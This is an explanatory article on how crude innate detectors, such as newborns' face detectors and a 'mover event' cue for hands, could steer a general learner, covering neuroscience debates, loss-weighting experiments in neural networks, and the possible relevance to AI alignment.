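# Innate Salience Signals: How Built-in Detectors Direct What a General Learner Models

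## What does it mean to tell a general learner what to model?

An innate salience signal is a brain signal that marks certain sights or sounds as important before an animal has learned anything about them. Psychologists proposed such signals to explain why newborn babies turn toward faces, and biologists had already proposed something similar for chicks, which have to learn what their mother looks like soon after hatching. More recently, a few AI safety researchers have taken up the idea because it suggests one way to steer a machine that builds its own model of the world.

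The idea addresses the problem that the world holds far more regularities than any learner could model. Clouds, ceiling cracks and the flicker of a lamp all contain patterns within patterns. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, imagines a machine guided only by curiosity, which keeps finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and never learns about people. Human babies do learn about people, and young squirrels, whose brains contain much the same sort of learning machinery, learn about nuts and places to bury them. Some of the difference comes from bodies and surroundings, since squirrels encounter more acorns than babies do. But exposure doesn't explain all of it, because babies spend much of their first weeks in view of blankets and window frames and don't grow up to be experts on window frames.

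Soon after birth, a baby turns her eyes toward three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth. Months later she knows her mother's face, from the front or in profile, and can tell it from a stranger's. But *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991), the paper behind much of this subject, describes an experiment in which babies whose average age was under two days already looked at their mother about 60 percent of the time when another woman's face was beside hers. Morton and Johnson suspect that the babies went by hairstyle or the outline of the head. In a related experiment, one-month-olds lost the preference when the faces were in profile. So a newborn may know something about her mother, but far less than she will know later.

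### Does the cortex start with any content?

Much of that later knowledge sits in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The brainstem and the hypothalamus lie beneath it and control breathing, hunger, reflexes and much else. The earliest vertebrates already had a simple forerunner of the cortex, so it is slightly misleading to call these lower regions the older parts of the brain, as people often do. Still, the cortex and the lower regions do seem to work in different ways.

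In *My computational framework for the brain* (2020), Byrnes describes a cortex that learns by prediction. It holds many small models at once, each predicting which signals will arrive next. Models gain influence when their predictions come true and lose it when incoming signals contradict them. They also combine, so models for "purple" and "jar" can form a model for a purple jar. An early model in the baby's cortex might predict that a dark patch of a certain size has another beside it. A later model might predict how both patches shift when the head turns, and a still later one that this arrangement goes with a particular voice. The baby needs no labels because her next experience corrects the models.

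A general learner can learn many domains with the same learning rules. Byrnes thinks that all parts of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm, with settings and connections to the eyes, ears and muscles that differ from part to part.

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), Byrnes makes the stronger claim that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume starts out useless to its owner and becomes useful only through experience, much as an artificial neural network does when its connection strengths begin as random numbers. This portion includes the cortex, the cerebellum at the back of the head, and the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. In his view, genes still supply these parts with learning rules, large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns at each age, but they don't supply content, so nothing in a newborn's cortex represents a face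 yet.

The evidence is mostly indirect. One argument is that if the same algorithm runs throughout the cortex, learning is the obvious reason that an adult's cortex handles vision in one place and language in another. Another concerns tiny neurons called granule cells. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so genes could hardly specify every connection. Indeed, fruit flies with identical genes differ in how comparable cells are wired. Signals that pass through locally random wiring are useless to an animal until a later stage learns what they go with. This argument is fair for the cerebellum and the regions of cortex that contain such cells, but weaker for other regions. Byrnes says his own confidence rests mainly on how much of psychology and neuroscience he has managed to explain while assuming the claim is true.

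Nativists reject the claim. A nativist about some body of knowledge thinks it is part of the mind's starting state, or develops from that state without needing outside input. Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* describes a range of such views. Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think the mind consists of many evolved modules, each for its own task. The developmental psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke hold a more moderate view, that people are born with a few systems of "core" concepts and learn plenty more. Carey counts three systems, for objects, agents with minds, and number. Spelke counts six, including one for social beings, which share experiences and form bonds. If Spelke is right, a baby looking at her mother already has some notion of what kind of thing her mother is.

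A classic experiment on objects shows how nativists argue. In 1985, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman let four-month-olds watch a screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest, then put a block in its path. In one version, the screen rose, hid the block and stopped against it. In the other, the experimenters secretly removed the block and the screen swung all the way over. Infants looked longer at the full swing, as if they expected the hidden block to still be there. Nativists infer that the concept of a lasting object must be inborn, since the infants had had so little chance to learn it. Byrnes's general reply to such findings is that even a three-month-old has had some four million waking seconds to learn from, and that learning may begin in the womb. The disagreement is about how much a good learner could extract from that much experience, and nobody has a firm figure.

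There is also an evolutionary argument for innate knowledge. Learning takes time and can be dangerous, so natural selection would tend to favour building in knowledge that every infant in every generation has needed. Empiricists answer that a theory with one source of knowledge is simpler than a theory with two. Cain doubts that this simplicity settles much, because the rest of the body consists of specialised organs and spiders spin webs without being taught.

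A brain could have salience signals, such as a face detector, whether or not it also has inborn concepts. But the less the cortex starts with, the more the detector has to account for. If Byrnes is right, any useful response a newborn has to faces must begin outside the cortex, unless she has already learned it.

### A crude detector and a rich learner

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem, and the parts that direct this learning, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. Genes mostly fix the Steering Subsystem, but some of it can adjust. For example, the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, keeps a map of sights aligned with a map of sounds, and corrects the alignment when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that this might take as few as eight adjustable numbers, whereas the cortex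 has billions.

The brain has separate equipment for spotting faces, even though the cortex will eventually do it far better, because genes cannot make use of what the cortex will learn. Some group of cells in a baby's cortex will one day respond to her mother's face, but which group depends on the course of her learning, so no gene can specify a connection from those cells to the muscles that turn her head. A detector is a simple, unlearned mechanism that fires on a crude cue, and because its place in the brain is predictable, genes can connect it to a response. Mice, for example, have a brainstem detector for birds of prey that connects directly to a circuit for running away.

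The cue can be very crude. Morton and Johnson coined the term CONSPEC for an inborn mechanism that contains rough information about what conspecifics, the members of an animal's own species, look like. For the human face, they thought three high-contrast blobs in the right places might be enough, and perhaps even two circles side by side. Such a detector would also respond to many things that are not faces, but it only has to pick out the parent's face from the common sights around a newborn, which is much easier than recognising faces in general.

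CONLERN is their name for the system that then learns what particular faces look like. They had no evidence that this system was specialised in human infants, so they assumed it was a general learner that becomes good at faces because the baby looks at so many of them.

A salience signal connects a built-in detector to the general learner by marking some input as important, so that the learner attends to it or learns more from it. The detector might do this just by turning a baby's eyes, which changes what her cortex receives, or it might send the cortex an internal signal to learn at that moment.

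### Knowledge, reward and learned attention

A newborn can have a face detector without knowing what faces mean. Morton and Johnson are willing to speak of the detector's information as innate knowledge of how a face is structured, but they add that nothing in their results shows that newborns have "any conception of the meaning of a face". The blobs carry no information about minds, feeding or who is safe. Spelke's inborn system for social beings would include some of that information, so evidence for a detector is not by itself evidence for her view. The corresponding mechanism in chicks is so unspecific that the head and neck of a similarly sized animal of another species attract a chick as well as a hen's do.

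Reward is harder to distinguish from a salience signal, because it can also direct what a learner models. A reward makes a learner more likely to repeat whatever brought it about. In 2020, Byrnes considered two ways the midbrain might lead a baby to model faces. It might turn her eyes to any face in range, so that her cortex would spend a disproportionate amount of time on faces and get good at predicting them. Or it might send a reward each time a face came into view, in which case she would learn to find faces by whatever means worked, such as crying until someone leaned over the cot. Either way she would end up with a good model of faces, but only the reward would give her a reason to seek them out. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes stresses that reward is only one of the signals the cortex receives from lower brain regions.

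What a system attends to, what it learns and what it acts on are different things, though people often conflate them. A salience signal directs the system's attention. If the learner is good enough and the input is rich enough, it will learn about what it attends to. It still need not act on behalf of what it models, just as a swindler can study a victim's wishes carefully without acting in the victim's interest. Byrnes traces human kindness to inborn drives beyond any interest in faces or voices.

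Babies also learn what to attend to. At several months old, a baby looks for her mother across a crowded room, and the blobs do not explain that. She has a model of her mother's face and of what tends to happen when it appears, and the model now guides her eyes. Morton and Johnson think that the cortex begins to take over the control of looking in the second or third month and inhibits the earlier pathway. The proposal is hard to test after some weeks of ordinary life, because a preference for faces could then come from the detector, from learning, or from both. The most telling experiments therefore use newborns, or animals whose experience the experimenters control.

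### From imprinting to AI safety

The idea has its roots in ethology, the study of animal behaviour. In 1937, Konrad Lorenz wrote about imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird becomes attached to something it has seen. He thought its purpose was to give the bird a sense of its own species. Peter Marler later wrote of inborn "templates" that guide what an animal learns. For human infants, Robert Fantz suggested in 1961 that an early interest in certain patterns focuses attention on things that will matter later. In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn and colleagues concluded that chicks have two separate systems, a predisposition to approach anything like a hen and a learning system that picks up the features of whatever the chick attends to. In *The two-process theory of face processing*, Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2015) credit Horn's work with inspiring the human version of this two-system account.

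That version met some resistance. A referee congratulated Morton and Johnson on their "temerity" in backing an idea that was more than 30 years old and that most developmental psychologists had rejected for nearly 20 years.

Byrnes extended the idea from faces to speech when a reader of his 2020 post asked in the discussion why only humans develop complex language. He replied that he expected the subcortex, the parts of the brain below the cortex, to contain an innate detector for human speech sounds and to signal to the cortex that these sounds are important to model. This was a guess, and he said he had not looked into the literature. Reynolds (2026) has since worked out a related position in detail in *An attentional-bias account of language emergence*. Reynolds argues that evolution gave humans a bias toward treating speech addressed to them, with eye contact and a rhythmic voice, as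 reliable evidence, rather than special machinery for syntax. Reynolds also proposes three tests, including a study of newborns' preferences.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, have a practical reason to care about this question. Suppose that an AI system learns its concepts from scratch and that its designers want it to act ethically. Ethics is at best a pattern somewhere in an enormous unlabelled structure, and early in training it may not exist yet. Byrnes points out that genes cannot specify which neurons will come to represent a child or a friend, so evolution must have solved the same problem. Adam Marblestone, in the magazine *Asterisk*, agrees that neuroscience may hold useful answers, but he cautions that developers do not train today's language models the way Byrnes thinks the brain learns, and that if such models turn out to be enough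 for general intelligence, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

A salience prior, the engineering counterpart of a salience signal, is a priority on some kind of input that designers build into an artificial learner before or during training. The detector can be easy to build. Byrnes notes that a drive to attend to human language would need only a classifier that can tell speech from other sounds with reasonable accuracy, which is trivial with current tools. He is unsure, though, whether an AI system would need such a drive.

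The usefulness of this approach depends on whether brains really work this way, with crude detectors steering a general learner toward faces, voices and other members of the species. It also depends on whether the method would carry over to AI, so that a built-in priority on people would reliably lead a system to form a rich preference model, an internal account of what people want that lets it predict their choices and judgements. Faces are easy to detect, but it is not obvious what the equivalent cue would be for a preference.

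## How can a crude detector shape a rich model?

Three dark blobs hold almost no information about faces, yet a baby whose eyes turn toward them ends up with a detailed model of her mother. The general learner gets the detail from the mother's face. The detector only has to influence that learning. It could change what the baby looks at, how much her cortex learns from each look, or what she tries to bring about. It could also label some of her experiences as examples of the same thing. A fifth possibility is that the head start lies in the brain's early wiring, which determines which signals reach the same patch of cortex.

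All five could operate at once. But they make different predictions about an animal that lacks the detector, so experiments could in principle tell them apart.

### Turning the eyes

Orienting changes which data a learner receives. Suppose faces would make up 2 percent of what a newborn saw if her eyes wandered at random. When the detector fires on a face at the edge of her view, her eyes turn toward it, bringing it to the centre, where vision is sharpest. If this happens often enough, faces might make up 25 percent of what she sees. Her cortex then gets far more practice at faces and a little less at other things.

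The detector's mistakes do little harm here. If it fires on an electrical socket, the baby looks at the socket and her cortex learns about sockets. Her cortex still corrects each prediction against the light that reaches her eyes, so the three blobs never become her definition of a face. A learner can therefore become far better at recognising faces than the detector that steered it.

If the detector only directs gaze, an infant without it should look at faces less often and learn about them more slowly, but still learn as much from each look. An experimenter could then make up for the missed looks by showing her more faces. If her model of faces were still poor, the detector must normally do more than direct gaze.

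### Learning more from each look

The detector could also leave the eyes alone and change how strongly the cortex learns. Engineers measure how badly a learner is doing by its loss, which adds up its prediction errors, and they train the learner by adjusting its connections step by step to bring the loss down. In a weighted loss, some errors count for more:

L = Σ w(x) × error(x)

Here x is an input, such as a glimpse of a face or a window frame, and w(x) is its weight. The error is the gap between what the learner predicted for that input and what actually came, and the sum runs over all the inputs. If the weight is 4 for faces and 1 for everything else, a mistake about a face changes the connections as much as four similar mistakes about window frames. The learning rate sets how much a learner adjusts for a given error, so in the simplest kind of training, a weight of 4 has the same effect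 as a fourfold learning rate for faces.

Suppose that a fraction p of the inputs are faces, that each carries weight w, and that mistakes about faces are about as large as mistakes about other things. Then the share of the learning signal that comes from faces is

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

In an invented example, faces are 2 percent of a baby's inputs and, with no extra weight, supply 2 percent of the learning signal. A weight of 4 raises that share to 7.5 percent. If the baby's eyes also turn toward faces, so that faces make up 25 percent of the inputs, the share becomes 57 percent. Two fairly modest mechanisms can have a large effect together because each multiplies the odds of faces to other inputs in the learning signal. Orienting raises those odds from 1:49 to 1:3, about a sixteenfold gain, and the weight then raises them fourfold, to 4:3.

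A crude detector does nearly as well as a perfect one. Suppose faces make up 2 percent of a baby's inputs, and each input the detector flags counts four times as much in learning. A perfect detector would raise faces' share of the learning signal to 7.5 percent, and one that misses a tenth of faces and flags a twentieth of everything else would raise it to 6.2 percent. The share will shrink as the baby gets better at predicting faces, because its errors about them get smaller.

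If the detector worked only by weighting, an infant without it would look at faces as much as other infants but learn less from each look. To test this, an experimenter would have to compare what infants with and without the detector had learned after the same amount of looking. The difference might fade with age, though, for a mathematical reason.

### When the weights stop mattering

Suppose the baby has seen a blurred shape in a doorway thousands of times. Of all the predictions her cortex could make about what comes next, one has the smallest average error. Multiplying all the errors by a weight of 4 doesn't change which prediction that is. So a learner with unlimited data and enough capacity to treat every input separately will end up with the same predictions whatever the weights are, as long as each weight is positive and depends only on the input.

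If an input has a weight of zero, the learner learns nothing from it. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of how developers prepare training data for language models, describes data selection as a kind of reweighting in which some weights are zero. On that view, orienting is an extreme form of weighting, because the baby learns nothing from what she doesn't see.

Weights matter once the learner has to compromise. A very limited learner might have to give the same answer to every input, even though the right answer is 1 for a face and 0 for anything else. It minimises its squared error by answering with the weighted average, which by the formula above is 0.02 without weights and about 0.075 with a weight of 4. Real learners are less limited, but the same problem arises when fitting a straight line to a curved set of points, where the weights determine which part of the curve the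 line fits well.

The statistician Shimodaira analysed such cases in 2000. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, extended the result to kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit much more flexible curves. They showed that as the data grow, the learner converges to the best approximation it can represent, and the weights determine which approximation counts as best. If the learner can represent the true answer, it converges to that answer under any weighting.

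Weighting also has drawbacks. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of problems in which the model can represent the truth, unweighted learning needs less data than weighted learning. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) argues that, with a finite sample, weights can make the result depend more on which examples the sample happened to include. A baby whose cortex put an enormous weight on the few faces she had met might learn incidental details of those faces, such as her father's glasses.

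### Weights in neural networks

No brain has unlimited data or capacity, so in practice it matters how soon the effect of the weights fades. Artificial neural networks provide some evidence. Many are large enough to fit every training example, so they come close to the case where weights shouldn't matter.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each, and gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new pictures a network classified as dogs. After a thousand passes through the pictures, most of the weightings had no visible effect. On average, 82 percent of the differently weighted networks agreed about a given test picture, compared with 78 percent of networks that differed only in their random starting point.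 *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small follow-up, found the same pattern.

The effect can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually stop such training after three or four passes through the data, but the most heavily weighted models took more than a hundred to settle. A penalty on large connection strengths also preserved part of the effect. When they removed some of the cat or dog pictures, the networks stayed lopsided even with extra weight on the remaining pictures of that animal. This suggests that orienting may have a more lasting effect than weighting, because a learner can't recover detail from faces it never saw.

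Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out why the effect fades. If some boundary separates all the cats from all the dogs in the training set, continued training moves the network toward the boundary with the widest margin on either side. That boundary's position depends on where the examples lie, and the weights affect only how fast the network approaches it. For linear classifiers, they proved an upper bound on the remaining gap that shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. If no boundary separates the two classes, the weights also affect the final result.

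Speed can matter a great deal to an infant, who needs to recognise her mother long before she has finished learning faces. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and only 10 each of the other two. Without weighting the loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. When the loss was weighted to make up for the imbalance, the network learned all four at a similar pace and did well on them by about step 70. With enough training, both versions would have reached the same result.

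Those networks had enough capacity to learn everything. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied what happens when capacity is limited. They trained small language models, with 70 million adjustable numbers, on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies of 320,000 people. When biographies made up between 10 and 25 percent of the text, the models could recall almost none of them. Recall began to rise steadily only above 30 percent. At a share of 20 percent, recall stayed near zero even when the researchers trained a model 16 times as long, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times.

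They compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity lowers its total loss most by storing whatever reduces error most per unit of space, so it stores common patterns of web text until the biographies become frequent enough. That threshold was lower for larger models. If faces compete for space in the cortex in this way, raising their share of the learning signal from 2 to 7.5 percent could have almost no effect or a decisive one, depending on where the threshold lies. The same would be true of an AI system with a built-in priority on people. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem for babies, though, because nearly everything a baby learns about one face helps her with the next, while knowing one invented person's birthplace doesn't help a model guess another's.

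A more recent experiment separates exposure from weight almost exactly. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers on 30 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and kept the mix at seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. When they doubled the weight on mathematics relative to knowledge, the score on a test of school mathematics rose from 27.67 to 38.59 percent. The score on a broad knowledge test also rose, from 31.40 to 32.27 percent, but each figure comes from a single run, so a gain this small could be luck. Even heavier weights raised the mathematics score further but eventually lowered the knowledge score.

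They also presented the same material in blocks. Models trained on the mathematics first and the general knowledge afterwards lost nearly 18 points on the mathematics test and finished below 1 percent. A detector that steered a baby toward faces for only a few weeks might have just as little lasting effect if she saw few faces afterwards, though most babies go on seeing them every day.

### Acetylcholine as a learning-rate signal

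Acetylcholine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, may work like a weight in the brain. In *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)*, Byrnes proposed that its level in a patch of brain sets how much that patch learns from what is happening.

He argues that an animal would benefit from changing its learning rate to suit the situation. Someone fighting a lion should remember as much as possible for next time. Someone sitting by a campfire can safely learn slowly, and has reason to, because a high learning rate makes a learner overwrite old memories and mistake random noise for a pattern.

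The evidence Byrnes collected fits reasonably well. Drugs that block one type of acetylcholine receptor can cause severe amnesia for new events. In one experiment, people on such a drug could still hold things in mind briefly and recall what they already knew, but did worse at tasks that required forming new memories. Animals learned faster when researchers used light to stimulate acetylcholine-releasing fibres that run to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotional learning. Byrnes also had the impression that when an animal attends to part of its view, acetylcholine rises in the matching part of the visual cortex. If so, a detector could use this mechanism to make the cortex learn more about a face.

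However, none of this evidence involves a face detector, and Byrnes wrote that he was no expert on acetylcholine and had only skimmed the literature. He also expects acetylcholine to do more than speed up learning. For example, people on the blocking drug reacted more slowly, which has no obvious connection to learning. Perhaps acetylcholine is mainly a signal of attention and arousal, and faster learning is one of several responses to it. Byrnes doubts it matters which description is right. A reader pointed to an existing hypothesis that acetylcholine signals that something uncertain is about to happen. Byrnes thought this was consistent with his own hypothesis, since uncertain moments are good times to learn.

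Attention also has effects that don't depend on learning. In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott built a neural network that is given a sample of one person's voice and then must identify a word spoken by that person among other talkers. The network amplifies whichever features were strong in the sample. It succeeded and failed in much the same conditions as human listeners, and like them it occasionally reported a word from the wrong talker. This kind of attention changes what a listener hears at the moment, whether or not the listener learns anything. So a stronger response in a baby's cortex when a face appears doesn't by itself show that the cortex is learning faster.

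### Reward and wishful thinking

If the detector triggers reward, the baby will also seek out faces that aren't in view. Without the detector, she should stop seeking them, though she might learn just as much from any face that someone put in front of her. This prediction is hard to test in ordinary life because faces come with milk and warmth, which would soon teach her to seek faces anyway.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning from reward. In a 2021 post, *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, Byrnes objected to the idea that it trains perception by strengthening whatever interpretation of a scene was followed by something good. If reward trained the visual system and the brain got a reward for seeing beautiful ocean views, he argued, the visual system would learn to interpret everything as a beautiful ocean view. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* illustrates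 the same problem with a lion attack. Someone mauled by a lion should become less inclined to visit lion country, but becoming less inclined to recognise lions would be disastrous.

The weighted loss can be used to quantify a similar error. Suppose the blurred shape in the doorway is the baby's mother half the time and a stranger the other half. A weight that depends only on the shape leaves the best estimate at 50 percent. But if errors count four times as much when it is her mother, the best estimate becomes 80 percent, and the baby sees her mother too often. The earlier result therefore holds only for weights that depend on the input and not on the outcome.

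Byrnes thinks perception learns by prediction instead, and that attention supplies the weights. Prediction errors also carry more information than rewards, just as a student learns more from a comment that an essay needs shorter paragraphs than from a comment that it was bad.

A 2016 paper by Marblestone, Wayne and Kording prompted the post. It pointed to reward-related signals in the primary visual cortex, the first region of cortex to process what the eyes take in. Byrnes read the main studies behind this and thought attention could explain their results. In one, monkeys looked at coloured dots that signalled more or less reward, and their visual cortex responded according to the dot's value. Byrnes suggested that the monkeys attended more closely to the valuable dots, and noted that the cells most affected by value were also strongly affected by attention. In another, rats had to lick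 a certain number of times for water, and activity in their visual cortex came to mark the moment when they expected it. When the experimenters changed the number of licks, the activity shifted to the new time, unless they had blocked acetylcholine in that part of the cortex. Byrnes took this to mean that the cortex was learning to predict a shift of attention, and that it couldn't learn without acetylcholine.

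Readers disagreed with Byrnes in the comments. One accepted that reward couldn't fully explain perception but thought it must play some part, because experts learn to see differently. The examples in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* include nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection, sometimes before the tests came back positive, and who at first couldn't explain how they knew. Byrnes replied that reward affects this kind of skill indirectly. The nurse learns where it is useful to look, her visual cortex learns faster about whatever she attends to, and after some years it is unusually good at recognizing the patterns that matter in her job. He then changed the opening of the post to say that reward was not *directly* involved.

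Another reader thought Byrnes was describing a badly built system. DeepMind's game-playing program learned to interpret Atari screens by adjusting its whole network according to the score, and it didn't start imagining high scores. Byrnes answered that the score came from the game, where the network couldn't alter it, but much of human reward depends on the cortex's own interpretation, as when a student is delighted to find top grades on a report card. The midbrain can't read, so it relies on the cortex to interpret the card. If reward also trained the cortex's reading, the student might come to see top grades on every card. A program that misread the screen this way would also lose the game and start again with better settings, while an animal that made similar errors might die. The reader still thought a brain could learn from internal rewards if they were reasonable guides to what was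 useful.

The reader also thought that curiosity, a drive to seek learnable information, could explain most of what people choose to look at. There is nothing to learn from a blank wall or random noise, but a lot to learn from a pattern slightly beyond the learner's present grasp. Byrnes replied, as he had with his cloud-watching machine, that learnable patterns are everywhere, and added that a baby can't know in advance that speech will be more worth learning than birdsong. Both allowed for some inborn bias on top of curiosity, though the reader thought it was very small.

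About a year and a half after publishing the post, Byrnes added a notice that readers shouldn't assume he still endorsed everything in it. He also narrowed the main claim to the early stages of perception and named the inferotemporal cortex, a higher visual region that helps recognise objects, as an exception. The wishful-thinking argument still seems right where a learner can earn a reward by changing its own interpretation, but it is weaker for a signal that the learner can't influence.

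### A teaching signal for hands and gaze

A teaching signal tells a learner what an input is an example of. If the signal comes from a simple built-in detector, the learner can't change it through wishful interpretation of the input. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes a broader version of this idea, which he first proposed in 2016, that evolution has equipped the brain with many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

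One of Byrnes's critics suggested in the comments how such a signal might work for a complex category. A crude detector fires whenever something roughly like a member of the category appears. During a sensitive period early in life, the brain connects the inborn response to cells in the cortex that tend to be active when the detector fires. The critic called this proxy matching. Byrnes agreed and sketched a version in which a detector in the superior colliculus signals the amygdala, which also receives rich visual information from the cortex. The amygdala learns which cortical patterns accompany the detector's firing, and can later trigger the response without the detector.

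The baby's inborn reaction to three blobs would then gradually become a reaction to her cortex's representation of faces. If her cortex already treats the front and side views of her mother as the same person, the reaction could extend to the side view, which the detector misses. But the amygdala would have to stop learning from the detector at some point, or the detector's failure to respond to faces in profile would keep training it not to treat them as faces. Byrnes suggests that this learning might stop after a critical period.

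The most complete working example concerns hands. Infants start to notice hands and what hands are doing within their first months, although hands are small, change shape constantly and often blend into their surroundings. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a computer model that learned to find hands, and then to judge where people were looking, from about 65 minutes of black-and-white video in which nobody had labelled the hands. The built-in part was a detector for "mover events", in which something moves into contact with a stationary thing and causes it to move or change.

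The detector works without any concept of an object or a hand. The program divides each frame into square cells of 30 by 30 pixels and searches for a cell that has been still for at least two seconds. Motion must then flow into the cell and out again within a second. After that, the cell must stay still for another two seconds and look different from before. When a hand picks up a cup, the cell where the cup stood goes through this sequence. If an arm merely passes in front of the cup, the cell ends up looking as it did at the start, and the detector doesn't fire.

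Whenever the detector fires, the program cuts out the surrounding patch of video, follows the moving object for two seconds, and treats all these images as examples of one category. About 65 percent of them showed a hand. Ullman and colleagues used 2,500 such patches, along with 2,500 from nearby areas, to train a standard image classifier. At first, the classifier found only 2 percent of the hands in new video, but 97 percent of its detections were correct.

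The model then trained itself, starting from the hands it had found. It tracked them to collect images of them in other positions. It also used an existing program for recognising body parts by their surroundings to learn where hands usually are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. The model could then learn a new appearance from an unfamiliar-looking hand at the end of a familiar arm, and a new posture from a familiar-looking hand in an unusual place. After three rounds, it did almost as well as a version trained on hands the researchers had labelled.

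Ullman and colleagues then tried other cues in place of mover events. For each cue they took the 2,500 patches of video that it marked most strongly, or a random 2,500 in the case of mover events, and counted how many contained a hand:

| Cue | Patches that showed a hand |
|---|---|
| A general detector of likely objects | 0.2% |
| General visual prominence | 0.5% |
| Features typical of images of people | 1.8% |
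| Any strong motion | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

The first three yielded too few examples of hands to train a useful detector. General motion did better, but still fell well short of mover events. When the researchers set both detectors to find 2 percent of the hands, the one trained on general motion was right 27 percent of the time and the one trained on mover events was right 91 percent of the time. They also tested whether babies might learn about hands by watching their own, using video from cameras close to two adults' heads. A detector trained on this video reached about 15 percent precision on freely moving hands, and never more than 5 percent on hands handling objects.

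These comparisons come close to removing the detector, and they suggest that without it, this learner would hardly have discovered hands. But the learner was limited, and an hour of video is very little compared with an infant's experience. A stronger learner with more data might pick out hands from general motion, or with no special cue. The videos also helped, since many showed actors moving objects on a table in front of a fixed camera.

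In the last stage, the model learned to follow gaze. People tend to look at an object as they reach for it, so at the start of each mover event the program found the person's face and stored a picture of it, labeled with the direction from the face to the point of contact. To judge a new face, it found the ten most similar faces in its memory and averaged their directions, giving more weight to closer matches. Ullman and colleagues trained it on seven people and tested it on an eighth, repeating this until they had tested it on each person. It came close to the accuracy of two adults who judged the same pictures. The researchers left out 80 of 887 pictures because the program found no face or both adults were off by more than 30 degrees, which made the test a little easier.

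This stage assumes a face detector, and the body-part program also works outward from the face. Ullman and colleagues used an existing detector built by engineers, because infants seem able to detect faces before they learn to follow gaze. The model therefore shows how face detection and mover events could together produce an ability that neither contains, but it doesn't explain where face detection comes from. An infant who couldn't detect mover events should be slow to learn about hands and then about gaze. One who couldn't detect faces might still find hands by their movements, but would have no detected face to link with a direction of gaze. Ullman and colleagues also suggest testing infants who regularly watch a mechanical device move objects about. If mover events are the teaching signal, these infants should come to expect of the device what they expect of hands.

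They note that infants might learn to detect mover events very early, perhaps from an even simpler ability, rather than being born able to do so. The teaching would work the same way in either case.

### Wiring before experience

A patch of cortex can learn how two signals go together only if both reach it. A patch that receives signals from both a baby's eyes and her ears can learn that her mother's face and voice go together. One that receives only visual signals can't learn this, however much attention the baby pays. By laying down the connections that carry signals to each region, genes can influence what the region learns without supplying any content.

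The other routes depend on wiring as well. In Byrnes's sketch, the detector's output and the cortex's representation of the scene have to reach the same part of the amygdala. In the model of gaze, the representation of the face has to be brought together with the direction of the hand. But wiring could also favour faces without a detector, by bringing together the kinds of signals that faces produce. In that case, changing the connections before a baby had learned anything would greatly affect what she learned about faces, but damaging a detector would not.

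One of Byrnes's critics recalled a proposal that the fetal brain generates simple face-like patterns of activity, which train the visual cortex before birth. In that case, the cortex would first learn from the crude pattern itself, which would not need to direct attention to anything. A newborn who turned toward three blobs might then be using a detector in her midbrain or a cortex already trained on similar patterns. Her behaviour would look much the same either way, so it would help to record activity in both regions.

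## Are animals born with a face detector?

Newborn babies and newly hatched chicks both favour face-like patterns before they have had much chance to learn about faces. The evidence that the preference is unlearned is stronger for chicks, because experimenters can hatch them in the dark and hide every face from them. Most of the babies studied had already spent hours or days among people. It is unclear whether either species has a detector for faces in particular, or a broader preference that faces happen to satisfy.

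### Measuring a newborn's preference

A newborn can't point or press a button, so psychologists measure how far she turns to follow something, or how long she looks at it. When they say she prefers a pattern, they mean only that she turns farther to follow it, or looks at it longer, than she does for another pattern.

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. They moved a drawing of a face, two scrambled versions of it and a blank past each baby. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow the face than any of the others, although they had not yet seen a real face. Morton and Johnson say that psychologists largely ignored this result. Other experiments had found no preference for faces at one month, and it was hard to see why babies would be born with a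 preference, lose it and then get it back.

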